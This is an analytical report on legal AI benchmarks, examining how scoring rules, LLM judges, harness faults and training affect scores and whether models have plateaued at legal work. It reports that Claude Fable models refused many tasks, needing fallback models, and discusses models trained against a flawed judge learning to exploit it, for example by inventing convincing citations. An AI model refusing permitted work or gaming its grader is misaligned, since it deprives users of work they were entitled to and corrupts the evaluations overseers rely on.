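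A tester can also apply an all-or-nothing rule to repeated attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts.

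The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get every variant right on every repeat, they averaged 85.8%. When one success in several attempts was enough, all five scored 100%. So they could solve every family of questions, but not reliably.

The stricter rule also separated models that had looked nearly tied. On a single try, the top five were within about 2 points of one another, but their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. With 136 families of questions, that gap is roughly three standard errors. The questions have short, definite answers, so grading errors are less likely to explain the gap than they would be on a legal memo. Of two models that tie on single attempts at legal work, one could still be much more dependable, and repeating the tasks would be a way to find out.

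### Why LAB's scores don't form a trend

The highest published LAB scores were 7.1% in May 2026, 14.2% in July and 27.1% in November. Although they roughly double each time, they don't form a single trend because each comes from a different version of the test.

| Date | Source | Top score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26, 2026 | Grupen and colleagues | 7.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 | Harvey's first held-out set, with judges from several model families |
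| July 7, 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 14.2%, Claude Fable 5 | Different harness and prompts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the only judge |
| November 19, 2026 | Vals AI | 27.1%, Gemini 4 Argon | Corrected tasks and a repaired harness, with two judges |

Comparing only Anthropic's models across the last two rows is no better than comparing the top scores. It would instead show a steep decline, from 14.2% for Claude Fable 5 in July to 5.0% for a later version, Fable 5.2, on the November leaderboard.

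Other versions are also in use. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* leaderboard, which it runs with Harvey, has a top score of 27.4%. That is almost the same as the top score at Vals AI, but Mercor lists 1,749 public tasks, while Vals AI uses 120 private ones. Artificial Analysis has since changed its scoring rule, so its new scores can't be compared directly with its July ones. Each task's score is now the share of judges on a panel that passed every criterion, or zero if the document contains a material hallucination (an important invented claim).

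Vals AI has also changed how it calculates the criterion pass rate. It used to count a criterion as met only if both judges passed it, and now it averages the two judges' pass rates. If the judges disagree on 4.3% of criteria, as GPT-5.5 and Opus did in the LangChain study, the change adds about 2 points to a model's score, more than the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparisons within the November leaderboard are safer because Vals AI reran every model from scratch for it.

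## How the test setup can hold a model back

To complete a LAB task, an agent has to open the client's documents, keep track of what it has read, write its own document and save it where the judges will find it. The agent depends on the harness at every step, so a capable model can score zero because of a fault in the harness.

### The faults that Vals AI repaired

Before its November run, Vals AI fixed several faults of this kind. One involved the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. An agent that reads a long set of contracts can fill the window before it finishes, and in the older version the task then failed. Version 1.1 instead condenses the earlier part of the session, a process called compaction, so the agent can keep working.

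The old file tools also lost finished work because they didn't convert the harness's placeholder folder names into real locations. A model could write a complete memo, save it to the output folder using the placeholder name, and score zero because the judges never received it.

The table lists the other main changes to the harness, some of which came from Harvey.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Likely effect of the problem on scores |
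|---|---|---|
| A "finish" tool, and a reminder if the model stops without using it | A pause or progress report ends the run | Unfinished work fails most criteria |
| A size limit on each tool result | One huge file fills the context window | The agent loses room for other documents |
| Images appear as images | A scanned page arrives as unreadable code | The agent misses facts that appear only in the image |
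| Judges can see Word comments | Judges miss advice written in the margin | False fails on criteria about that advice |
| Judges give reasons before a verdict | Judges decide too hastily | Errors in both directions |
| Judges retry after a technical error | A criterion gets no valid verdict | Probably a false fail |

Vals AI had found an earlier fault in how the judges read redlines. Tracked changes in Word show which words an editor deleted and added, but the software that prepared submissions for the judges didn't preserve this markup. A judge could read the revised lease but couldn't see what the model had deleted. Even a perfect redline could fail a criterion about a deletion, and therefore the whole task. Harvey has since added Vals AI's fix to its public code.

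Vals AI made the version 1.1 changes together, so the November scores don't show how much each repair contributed. Under all-pass scoring, fixing a fault raises a model's score only through tasks where the rest of its work was flawless. For example, if a fault ruins 10% of tasks at random, a model that would otherwise score 30% loses 3 points, while one that would score 5% loses half a point.

As with grading errors, the gap between two models closes completely only if the fault affects the better model more often. Suppose a new model reads every document in full and would complete 40% of the tasks, but it overflows its context window on a quarter of those, which lowers its score to 30%. An older model skims, never overflows and completes 30%, so the two models score the same.

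Repairs to the test setup can also keep information from the model. Compaction may drop a detail that the rubric requires, and a limit on tool results can cut off the end of a long contract.

### Refusals, effort and tools

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes two ways testers handled refusals by Claude Fable 5. They could count a refusal as a failure, which measures what Fable 5 does alone. Or they could let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead, which is closer to what a customer would get.

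How tasks completed with help from fallback models are scored matters a great deal on some tests. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks on SRE Bench, a software operations test. Counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.9% to 10.7%. On LAB, the same change cut the score only from 6.7% to 5.8%, a difference of one task out of 120.

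Changing a model's reasoning effort can affect its score as much as switching to a newer model. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.1% at medium effort ($2.49 per task) and 15.0% at maximum effort ($6.35 per task). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 8.6% at maximum effort. A tester who compared the old model at maximum effort with the new one at medium would have seen no progress, although the new model scored much higher when both ran at maximum effort.

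Tools may explain another difference on that leaderboard. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, which scored 20.8%, appears to be a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with a built-in legal search index, though it may also differ from the general model in other ways.

Even on short questions, scores can depend on the setup. LegalBench's prompts date from when models just continued a piece of text. Harvey explains that a modern chat model may reply "the mark is fanciful" when the answer key has "fanciful", which fails an exact-match check. Harvey avoided this by forcing its own model to answer in a fixed format.

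### Why did Claude Fable 5.2 score 5%?

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5.0% on the November Vals AI leaderboard, ranking 37th of 44 models. Fable 5 had scored much higher on other versions of LAB, including a record 13.3% that Harvey (2026) reported in June.

| Date (2026) | Tester | Model | LAB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Harvey | Fable 5 | 13.3% |
| July | Artificial Analysis, first version | Fable 5 | 14.2% |
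| September | Vals AI | Fable 5.1 | 6.7% |
| November | Vals AI, version 1.1 | Fable 5.2 | 5.0% |
| After the November release | Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Fable 5.2 | 7.2% |

On 120 tasks, 14.2% is 17 completed tasks and 5.0% is the equivalent of six. That gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. A general decline is even less likely, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the model as better at coding, reasoning and vision, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74 models on a general index.

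Fable 5.2's low score at Artificial Analysis doesn't rule out a problem with Vals AI's setup, even though the two companies use different harnesses and judges. Artificial Analysis gives a zero for any material hallucination, and Vals AI has no equivalent rule. Fable 5.2 averaged 0.75 material hallucinations per task. If they were scattered at random, about 47% of its documents would contain none (e^(−0.75) ≈ 0.47). Dividing 7.2% by 0.47 suggests that it would have scored about 15% without the rule.

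The next table shows the same calculation for every model that is both on the Vals AI leaderboard and among Artificial Analysis' top 15 entries, using the maximum or highest listed effort.

| Model | Artificial Analysis score | Material hallucinations per task | Estimated score without the rule | Vals AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder Full | 13.1% | 0.62 | 24% | 23.3% |
| Wonder | 10.0% | 0.89 | 24% | 23.8% |
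| Grok 4.7 | 9.4% | 0.74 | 20% | 18.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 0.06 | 16% | 16.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 0.75 | 15% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 9.4% | 0.36 | 13% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 11.1% | 0.05 | 12% | 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 0.03 | 9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.9% | 0.09 | 8% | 6.3% |

For seven of the nine models, the estimate is within 2 points of the Vals AI score. Fable 5.2 is the largest exception, which suggests that something about the Vals AI run held it back.

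The estimate is crude, though. It gives an implausible 48% for Muse Spark 1.3, a model with many hallucinations, so hallucinations must sometimes cluster in the same documents. Fable 5.2 met only 91.0% of the criteria at Artificial Analysis, and GPT models with similar criterion pass rates and few hallucinations scored between 7% and 11%, so 15% is probably too high for Fable 5.2. A true rate of 10% would still be twice its Vals AI score, but chance could explain much of that difference.

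Vals AI gives no explanation for the score, and the cause is unknown. The main candidates are:

- The harness may suit Anthropic's models badly. Its best model on the Vals AI leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5, came 28th with 10.4%. The version 1.1 changes can't have started the problem, because Fable 5.1 was already at 6.7% in September.
- Fable 5.2 may have refused tasks. Fallbacks made little difference to the earlier Fable models' LAB scores, but the November leaderboard doesn't report refusals.
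- Vals AI's judges may be stricter with Fable 5.2's way of writing. Anthropic's testers found that it communicates more clearly than earlier Fable models. If it does so partly by leaving out details, it will miss criteria.
- Later Fable models may really be worse at this kind of work. Harvey (2026) found the opposite for Fable 5.1, with the largest improvement over Fable 5 in litigation, but it published no scores and sells access to the model.

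Low reasoning effort is a less likely explanation for the drop in scores, since Fable 5.2 scored 6.4% at medium effort and 7.2% at maximum on the Artificial Analysis test. The November Vals AI leaderboard doesn't include Fable 5 or 5.1. Running them there would show whether the model or the setup caused the drop.

### What a legal harness did for a small model

A student project at Stanford in spring 2026 tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, and changed only the harness. The students built a legal harness that first classifies the assignment, for example as drafting or comparison. It then has the model tie each part of its output to a source document, record its findings in a structured form and repair any gaps before writing the final document.

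On 188 of LAB's public tasks, the model met 40.3% of the criteria with the ordinary harness and 69.1% with the legal one. It didn't meet all the criteria for any task with either harness, so its official all-pass score would not have improved.

The model didn't change between the two runs, so it can't have learned any law. It could already read a clause and extract the right fact, but it needed help deciding what to look for and checking for what it had missed. This is hidden ability only in a limited sense, because the harness supplied the planning while the model did the reading and writing. A lawyer using the model without the harness would get the weaker work.

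Part of the gain may come from a better fit to the rubric. The students found the harness through about 200 rounds of automated search on LAB, and a model pushed to list every figure and source will tend to meet more of the rubric's criteria. But GPT-5.5 fell from 85.5% to 75.6% with the same harness. If the harness only made documents look better to the judge, GPT-5.5 should have gained too. The harness probably hindered GPT-5.5 because the students had tuned it for a small, less capable model.

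A harness can also change the gap between two models. GPT-5.5 led Qwen by 45 points with the ordinary harness but by only 6.5 with the legal one. A tester who used only the legal harness would have underestimated the gap.

The students also trained Qwen directly, rewarding it for meeting LAB criteria. After training, it met 67.5% of them with the ordinary harness, almost as many as it had met with the legal harness before training. So the model could learn to do most of what the legal harness had helped it do. But the same LLM, GPT-5.4-mini, graded both the training and the final test, so the model may partly have learned what that grader rewards.

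### Harvey Tenet: training on legal assignments

Harvey used similar training on a much larger model. Its Tenet model started as Kimi K3, an open-weight model that outsiders can download and modify. Harvey and the AI infrastructure company Fireworks AI trained it on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. An LLM judge scored each attempt, and the reward combined the share of criteria met, the number of legal issues solved and a bonus for perfect work.

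Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out LAB tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points, or about 11 tasks, which implies that Kimi K3 completed roughly 10%. Fireworks AI's *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* reports that the cost per task barely changed, from $5.62 to $5.92, so the gain didn't come simply from more computing.

The two models didn't have quite the same setup. Harvey ran Tenet with a finish tool but took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI. On the repaired November leaderboard, which also has a finish tool, Kimi K3 scored 12.9% at $4.14 per task. That cost differs from the baseline's, which suggests that Harvey's baseline came from an earlier run. So some of the 9 points may come from the harness, though the repairs might have raised Tenet's score too.

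On LAB Contracts, a related test, Tenet's gain was 2 points. With 50 tasks, that is one more completed task.

Tenet also improved substantially on two agent tests that it hadn't seen in training. One was the corporate law part of Mercor's APEX Agents, where Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness but used Mercor's published scores for the other models. Harvey's harness alone raised Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5% and Fable 5's by 7.7%, but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2%.

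The other test, Redline Bench, is better evidence of new ability. In this benchmark from the legal company Crosby, models negotiate a contract over several rounds. Harvey used Crosby's standard harness and judging setup. A model that had only learned to satisfy LAB's rubrics probably wouldn't have improved much on Redline Bench. But lawyers wrote rubrics for Redline Bench too, so habits such as adding more detail could raise scores on both tests.

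Tenet's scores held steady on tests of legal knowledge, including LegalBench, so its training probably made it more thorough and better at handling files without teaching it much law. Kimi K3 may already have been able to work this well on a good attempt, in which case the training made good attempts more common. Running both models repeatedly would show whether Tenet completes tasks that Kimi K3 fails every time.

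Harvey separated the effects of harness and training more cleanly in another experiment, which tested models on reviewing company records before an acquisition. A single task can involve 80 million tokens (units of text, each about three-quarters of a word), far more than fits in any of these models' context windows. No ordinary setup met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey then gave another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, a harness that let it search the records with code and assign parts of the review to other agents. With this harness, it met 46.1% of the criteria before training and 60.1% after training in the same harness. The improvement came largely from learning to delegate more of the reading.

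## What a real capability plateau would look like

Tests, graders and harnesses can all hide progress, but models may also have stopped getting better at legal work. The Maryland professors wrote that a plateau "makes theoretical sense", but they don't explain why in the abstract and conclusion reproduced on TaxProf Blog. The usual argument for a plateau in law starts with how developers train models.

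### Why progress in law might stop

After a model learns to predict text, developers improve it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when a program can do the grading. A computer can check every step of a formal proof in mathematics, where AI has recently made some of its fastest progress, and it can test code by running it. A model can practice on huge numbers of such problems and get mostly correct feedback.

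Legal work has no such automatic check, so the developer has to rely on an LLM judge or pay lawyers. A judge's mistakes also do more damage as tasks get harder. Suppose a share p of the model's attempts are good, and the judge passes a share a of good work and b of bad work. Among the attempts that pass, the share that are really good is

ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

The table shows this for a perfect checker and two of the earlier hypothetical judges, the fairly accurate one (a = 0.95, b = 0.10) and the generous one (a = 0.98, b = 0.60).

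| Share of attempts that are good | Perfect checker | Fairly accurate judge | Generous judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 90% | 62% |
| 10% | 100% | 51% | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% |

When the model gets a task right half the time, nine in ten of the attempts that the fairly accurate judge passes are correct. But if the model gets the task right only 1% of the time, more than nine in ten of the passed attempts are wrong. A leading model has the most to learn from tasks that it rarely gets right.

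If the judge's mistakes are random, they only slow training. A good attempt is still much more likely to pass than a bad one, so the developer can run more attempts and average out the errors. Consistent mistakes are worse, because the model learns to exploit them. Training against a judge like the one in the Polish study would teach a model to make up convincing citations.

Lawyers could give better feedback, but they are slow and expensive. Law firms have large archives of memos and contracts, but most are confidential, and a finished memo doesn't come with an explanation of what makes it good. Lawyers also disagree about standards, as the Thai bar examiners did about the missing good-faith exception. Training on the lenient examiners' grades would do little to teach a model the exception.

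The Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a multiple-choice test of reasoning and reading, provides a contrast that fits this argument. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* documents a language model answering every question on an official version correctly. The LSAT has definite answers and doesn't test knowledge of law, so it is much closer to the problems reinforcement learning handles well.

But the same paper contains some evidence against the argument. Smaller models trained to imitate stronger ones scored far below the best models, even though they wrote out their reasoning in the same format. A second model, which had learned to grade individual reasoning steps from the LSAT's official explanations, helped narrow the gap. So expert explanations can improve feedback on reasoning, at least on a test like this one.

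Rubrics do something similar for legal documents. A judge checks a memo against dozens of narrow criteria instead of deciding whether the whole memo is good. Harvey's Tenet model improved through this kind of training. According to Blockchain News, Harvey and Applied Compute also used reinforcement learning on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model. They graded its work with the inexpensive GPT-5 Mini, after refining the grading to match the verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

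But a model that matches stronger models may not match lawyers, and somebody still has to write the rubrics. The theory is therefore a good reason to expect slower progress in law than in mathematics, and it could explain a plateau in skills that rubrics capture badly, such as judging which arguments to leave out. It is a weaker reason to expect models to stop improving at legal work as a whole.

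### What the plateau view predicts

If models have reached a plateau in law, successive models should score about the same on a hard test, well below what flawless work would score. The test would need enough tasks to detect any improvement large enough to matter, and expert lawyers would need to grade it, because an LLM judge might miss the gains. Several developers' models should show the same pattern, since a single company can have a bad release or neglect law. The same models should also still be improving at work that a program can check. If they weren't, AI progress would have slowed in general, which the difficulty of grading legal judgment wouldn't explain.

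A tie between developers on an easy test is weak evidence that they have hit the same limit. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Launches, Sets New Legal AI Benchmarks* (Ding, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 averaged 91.1% on BigLaw Bench and got perfect scores on 43% of tasks, nearly the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on Harvey's harder LAB test, Opus 4.8 completed 10.4% of the tasks, and Harvey had measured GPT-5.5 at 2.1%. That gap is about 2.7 standard errors on 120 tasks.

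### What LegalReasonBench found

LegalReasonBench leaves much more room for improvement than BigLaw Bench, since its best score is 50.8%. micro1 designed it to show which parts of a model's legal reasoning go wrong.

The median of the 50 matters has 116 pages of documents. The model works through two to five assignments per matter, 122 in all, and most require a legal memo. Later assignments usually add something new, such as a filing from the other side. The model keeps access to its earlier work, as a lawyer returning to a case would.

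Of the 2,236 criteria, 1,883 award points and 353 deduct them for errors such as misstating the record. An assignment's score is the net points earned divided by the points available, with a minimum of zero.

A separate panel of LLMs sorted the criteria using IRAC, a framework American law students learn for spotting the issue, stating the rule, applying it to the facts and reaching a conclusion. The component scores in the table leave out penalties, so most are higher than the overall scores.

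| Model | Overall | Issue | Rule | Application | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50.8% | 74.2% | 56.6% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.6% | 67.6% | 55.9% | 55.4% | 56.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.5% | 67.0% | 52.1% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 40.4% | 63.6% | 51.1% | 44.4% | 42.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 40.4% | 49.7% | 47.2% | 43.0% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.6% | 63.2% | 44.0% | 44.8% | 48.2% |
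| GPT-6 Astra | 39.5% | 64.9% | 45.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31.9% | 51.6% | 35.4% | 31.3% | 32.8% |

All eight models did better at spotting issues than at stating or applying the law. The gap between spotting issues and applying the law is statistically significant for six models, and the gap between spotting issues and stating the law is significant for four. But the eight results aren't independent, because every model was graded on the same criteria. Only 7% of those criteria, roughly 160, are about spotting issues. If they happen to be easy, every model will look good at it.

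Lawyers might show the same pattern, since noticing that a contract raises a question about damages is usually easier than working out the answer. micro1 reports no scores for human lawyers, so it is hard to say whether 50.8% is poor work or what the highest achievable score is.

The biggest drop came when models had to find the law themselves. In 28 of the matters, the files include the governing law and the model may not do outside research. In the other 22, the model has to search the web. Rule scores were 26 to 38 percentage points lower on these 22 matters, and Application scores were 11 to 25 points lower. Fable 5.1 stated the right rule about four times in five when the files contained it, and about two times in five when it had to search for it.

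Some of that drop may be due to the matters themselves, since the open and closed sets contain different cases. micro1 also reviewed 64 failures on open matters to see what caused them. In most, the model never found the governing authority. In a fifth, it found the authority and stated it correctly but misapplied it.

Searching more didn't seem to help. GPT-6 Astra made about 116 web calls per open matter and Muse Spark 1.3 only 17, but their overall scores were within a point of each other. The tools micro1 lists include web search but not the subscription legal databases lawyers use, so better tools might raise these scores without a better model.

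The strongest models also made more of the errors that carry penalties. Argon, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each triggered about one penalty in four, compared with one in eight for GPT-6 Astra. For example, a model that applied the "abuse of discretion" standard to the refused jury instruction lost 30 points. Length is part of the explanation, because a longer document has more room for both correct points and mistakes. Argon's typical document had about 10,600 words and GPT-6 Sol's about 2,700. When micro1 adjusted the scores for length, the gap between the two models shrank from 18.9 points to 12.9.

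### Why a weakness is not yet a plateau

These results are a snapshot of eight models, so they can't show a plateau, which is a lack of change over time. Applying the law could be the models' weakest skill and still be improving fast, for example if successive models had scored 20%, 35% and 50% on it.

Comparing weaker models with stronger ones gives a hint about which skills have stopped improving. From GPT-6 Sol to Gemini 4 Argon, Application scores rise by 26.6 points and Issue scores by 22.6. If all models had hit the same limit in applying the law, their Application scores would be close together. Application, which micro1 identifies as a weakness, is one of the skills where the best models are furthest ahead, although some of that lead comes from writing more.

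Stronger models triggered more penalties on this test, when they should have triggered fewer if they were better at leaving out wrong or irrelevant law. That makes selection a better candidate for a plateau than application, but showing a plateau would require testing successive models from one developer.

LegalReasonBench contains one comparison over time. In micro1's first release, in May 2026, models often skipped image exhibits and then invented their contents. In the later version, every model opened every image exhibit on every run. micro1 had changed the test environment between the two versions, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the models.

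The models still struggled to use what they saw. micro1 reviewed 60 failures on criteria that depended on an image or a scanned document. In 48 of them, the model had obtained the necessary information but went wrong afterward, most often by failing to draw the legal conclusion. A weakness can therefore persist in the overall scores while its cause changes, in this case from not looking at a photograph to not recognizing why it matters.

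micro1 has since tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, whose predecessors are in the table, but its written analysis covers only the original eight models. The test should be able to detect fairly small improvements. Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5.5 is statistically significant at 4.1 points, because the two models worked on the same matters and partial credit uses more of the information in each document. LAB's all-pass score would need a much larger difference.

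### Successive models on the same test

Vals AI's November LAB leaderboard includes several pairs of models in which one succeeds the other, all scored on the same version of LAB. The table lists every pair whose names make the succession clear, excluding preview versions. The last column is calculated as if the two scores were independent.

| Older model | Newer model | Older score | Newer score | Change (points) | Change in standard errors |
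|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling Small | Inkling 2 Small | 2.9% | 21.7% | +18.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | 7.1% | 16.3% | +9.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | 6.3% | 12.1% | +5.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Qwen 4 Max | 15.4% | 21.3% | +5.8 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12.9% | 11.7% | −1.3 | −0.3 |

Four of the five successors scored higher, two of them by a statistically significant margin, which is not what we would expect from a plateau across developers. The Kimi models differ by only one or two tasks, so they are effectively tied.

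Some of the gains may come from using more tokens per task. Inkling 2 Small used 19 times as many as Inkling Small, which may explain most of its improvement. But GPT-6.2 Astra used about half as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra and cost $7.33 per task instead of $25.46.

Artificial Analysis, using a different harness and different judges, also measured an improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The share of criteria met rose from 90.6% to 93.8%, so the newer model missed about a third fewer criteria. OpenAI released the two models only about two months apart.

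Someone who thinks models have plateaued could reply that LLM judges graded all of this work, and that developers may have trained on LAB's public tasks and rubrics, or on similar ones. Models could then have learned to satisfy this style of rubric without becoming much better at law. The private tasks would only partly protect against this, because they have the same format. This is a reasonable reply, but anyone who makes it has to accept that scores on hard tests are not flat.

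The results for Anthropic's Opus models are harder to interpret. On Harvey's private LAB set, Opus 4.6 scored 4.2%, Opus 4.7 7.1%, Opus 4.8 10.4% and Opus 5 11.7%. The rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is about 2.2 standard errors. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only one or two tasks, though Harvey (2026) described its score as "a meaningful step up" from earlier Opus models.

Opus 5.5 then scored 9.2% on the November leaderboard. The difference from the earlier 11.7% is three tasks out of 120, or about 0.6 standard errors. The two runs also differed in their use of Vals AI's harness and Harvey's corrections to the tasks. Opus 5 isn't on the November leaderboard, so it can't be compared directly with Opus 5.5 there.

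The same model can score very differently on different versions of a test. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that the model completed 23.6% of 1,235 public LAB tasks, twice its rate on Harvey's private set, although it met about 94% of the criteria on both. Anthropic used its own harness and different tasks, and excluded 16 defective tasks before testing. It had also fixed its grading software to show tracked changes and recover documents that had been cut off. Anthropic estimates that these fixes add only 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so they can't explain most of the difference.

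Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as a major improvement over Opus 5, and the model's *System Card* (2026) mentions gains in long professional tasks. Neither is specific to law. Better evidence comes from APEX-Agents, in which models use office software to do multi-hour assignments in corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Opus 5 at 65.8% and Opus 5.5 at 73.5%, with a margin of error of about 5 points on each score.

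If those are 95% margins, the 7.7-point gain is about 2.1 standard errors, so it is probably real. It might not be a gain in law, though, because the score combines all three professions. If each had equal weight and the law score hadn't changed, the other two would need to have risen by an average of 11.6 points, which is a big jump but possible.

Mercor's results also include the closest match to a plateau. APEX-1 asks for a single written answer to a professional task in law, banking, consulting or medicine. Three successive Meta models, Muse Spark 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, scored about the same (73.8%, 75.6% and 74.0%), and the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were within about 2.5 points of the top score. Nominally, there were still about 25 points to gain.

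The highest achievable score on APEX-1 could be well below 100%, and the combined score could hide changes in performance on legal tasks. The benchmark could also miss a 2- or 3-point improvement, since each score has a margin of error of over 2 points.

### Which kind of plateau fits

A plateau across all legal work fits the evidence badly. Scores have risen within several model families on LAB, a hard test that still leaves plenty of room for improvement. Experts graded the Maryland exams but not LAB, though eight exams per model were too few to rule out a substantial improvement. The APEX-1 results fit a plateau better, but only if the test leaves ample room for higher scores and the law scores are as flat as the total.

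A plateau is more plausible in certain skills, especially finding the governing law and leaving out what doesn't apply. All eight models on LegalReasonBench did much worse when they had to do their own research, and the strongest ones triggered the most penalties. Good training feedback for these skills is also scarce, because it takes an expert to notice that a memo missed the controlling case, and a rubric covers only the wrong arguments that its author thought of. The evidence so far shows that models are weak at these skills, but it doesn't show that they have stopped improving.

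Grading difficulty doesn't explain every flat score. On OfficeQA, which asks for precise figures from old US Treasury bulletins, Anthropic reports 77.6% for Opus 4.8 and 78.1% for Opus 5. A program can easily check the answers, so the difficulty of grading legal judgment can't be the reason. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows that a program also grades, the same two models went from 17.0% to 26.0%. An upgrade can therefore raise one automatically graded score much more than another, and a flat score in law may also have nothing to do with how hard law is to grade.

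## Checks that tell the explanations apart

When two models tie, a tester can often narrow down the cause without waiting for the next release. The table lists seven checks, roughly from least to most effort, and the results to expect if each explanation is the only cause. In every row except the last, the new model really is better at the work.

| Explanation | 1. Uncertainty of the difference | 2. Expert-written answers put through the grader | 3. Questions every strong model fails | 4. Blind regrading by experts | 5. Experts' choice between two answers | 6. Harder test | 7. Other harness, more effort |
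|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Large | Well above the models | Mostly real mistakes | Small gain, hard to confirm | Slight preference for new model | Gap may open | No consistent change |
| Ceiling in questions or key | Small | Close to the models | Wrong keys, unclear questions | Both models mostly right | New model | Gap opens | Still flat |
| Grader error | Small | Low, if the grader is too strict | Good answers marked wrong | New model ahead | New model | Flat with the same grader | Still flat |
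| Scoring rule | Small | Well above the models | Nearly complete answers | New model makes fewer errors | New model | Flat under the same rule | Still flat |
| Harness | Small | Well above the models | Missing or cut-off work | No gain | No preference | Flat in the same harness | Gap opens |
| Capability plateau | Small | Well above the models | Real mistakes | No gain | No preference | Still flat | Still flat |

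A harness fault and a capability plateau look the same in five of the seven columns. Experts can judge only the work a model produced, so they can't tell what it would have written with better tools or more time. A tester who skips the last check can therefore mistake a harness fault for a plateau, even if many lawyers review the answers.

### Checks that need little or no expert time

A tester who has question-by-question results for both models can compute a paired confidence interval for the difference in their scores without further testing. Suppose only gains of 5 points or more would matter. If the interval runs from −6 to +8, the test needs more questions. If it runs from −1 to +2, noise isn't masking a gain of that size.

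The tester can also rescore the same verdicts by criterion pass rate to see whether that rate rose while the all-pass rate stayed flat.

The next check estimates the ceiling by grading the reference answers. Xiao and Cai ran the answer key for a LegalBench tax task through the task's scoring code. Test makers who have an expert-written answer to every question can do the same with an LLM judge.

This estimate can be wrong in either direction. The lawyer who wrote the answer often wrote the rubric too, so an equally good answer by a different lawyer might score lower. The expert's answer may also not be the best possible one. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) reports that attorneys preferred CoCounsel Legal's response to the expert-written reference on nearly 40% of 50 tasks. Thomson Reuters was testing its own product, but even a much smaller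 share would mean a model can beat the experts' score.

Testing the grader on good answers can reveal only false fails. To find false passes, a lawyer can copy some of those answers, make one serious error in each copy, such as leaving out an exception, and count how many the grader still passes.

### Having experts read the work

Because lawyers' time is expensive, the questions that every strong model fails are a good place to start their review. For each one, a lawyer decides whether the answer key is wrong, the question is unclear, the grader rejected a good answer, the harness lost some of the work, or the models got the law wrong. Only the last is evidence of a weakness in the models.

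Regrading is a more direct test of the grader. The tester picks a random sample of questions, removes the model names from both models' answers and has experts grade them in random order. If the experts find a large gain where the LLM judge found none, the judge missed a real improvement.

The experts need to grade a fairly large sample. If two models get different results on about a fifth of 200 questions, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points would go unnoticed. More than one expert should grade each answer. When three legal experts graded the same exam answers for Fan and colleagues, the correlation between each pair was only 0.66 to 0.75.

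### Choosing the better of two answers

Instead of grading each answer, experts can read two and pick the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a quality q. An expert prefers A's answer to B's with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(q_A − q_B)))

If lawyers prefer each new model to the previous one 60% of the time, q rises by about 0.4 with every release. The scale has no top score, so q can keep rising. A tester needs roughly 200 comparisons on separate tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference.

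Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, compared this method with rubrics. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 of Harvey's BigLaw Bench tasks at three levels of quality by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate at things like precision and depth. Fifty-one lawyers took part. For each task, a lawyer either scored the three answers with a rubric or chose the better answer in each pair.

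The pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did, with an average correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 after the researchers pooled the judgments on each task. Each choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score. When the researchers compared answers of different quality one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, so a rubric can miss differences that lawyers notice.

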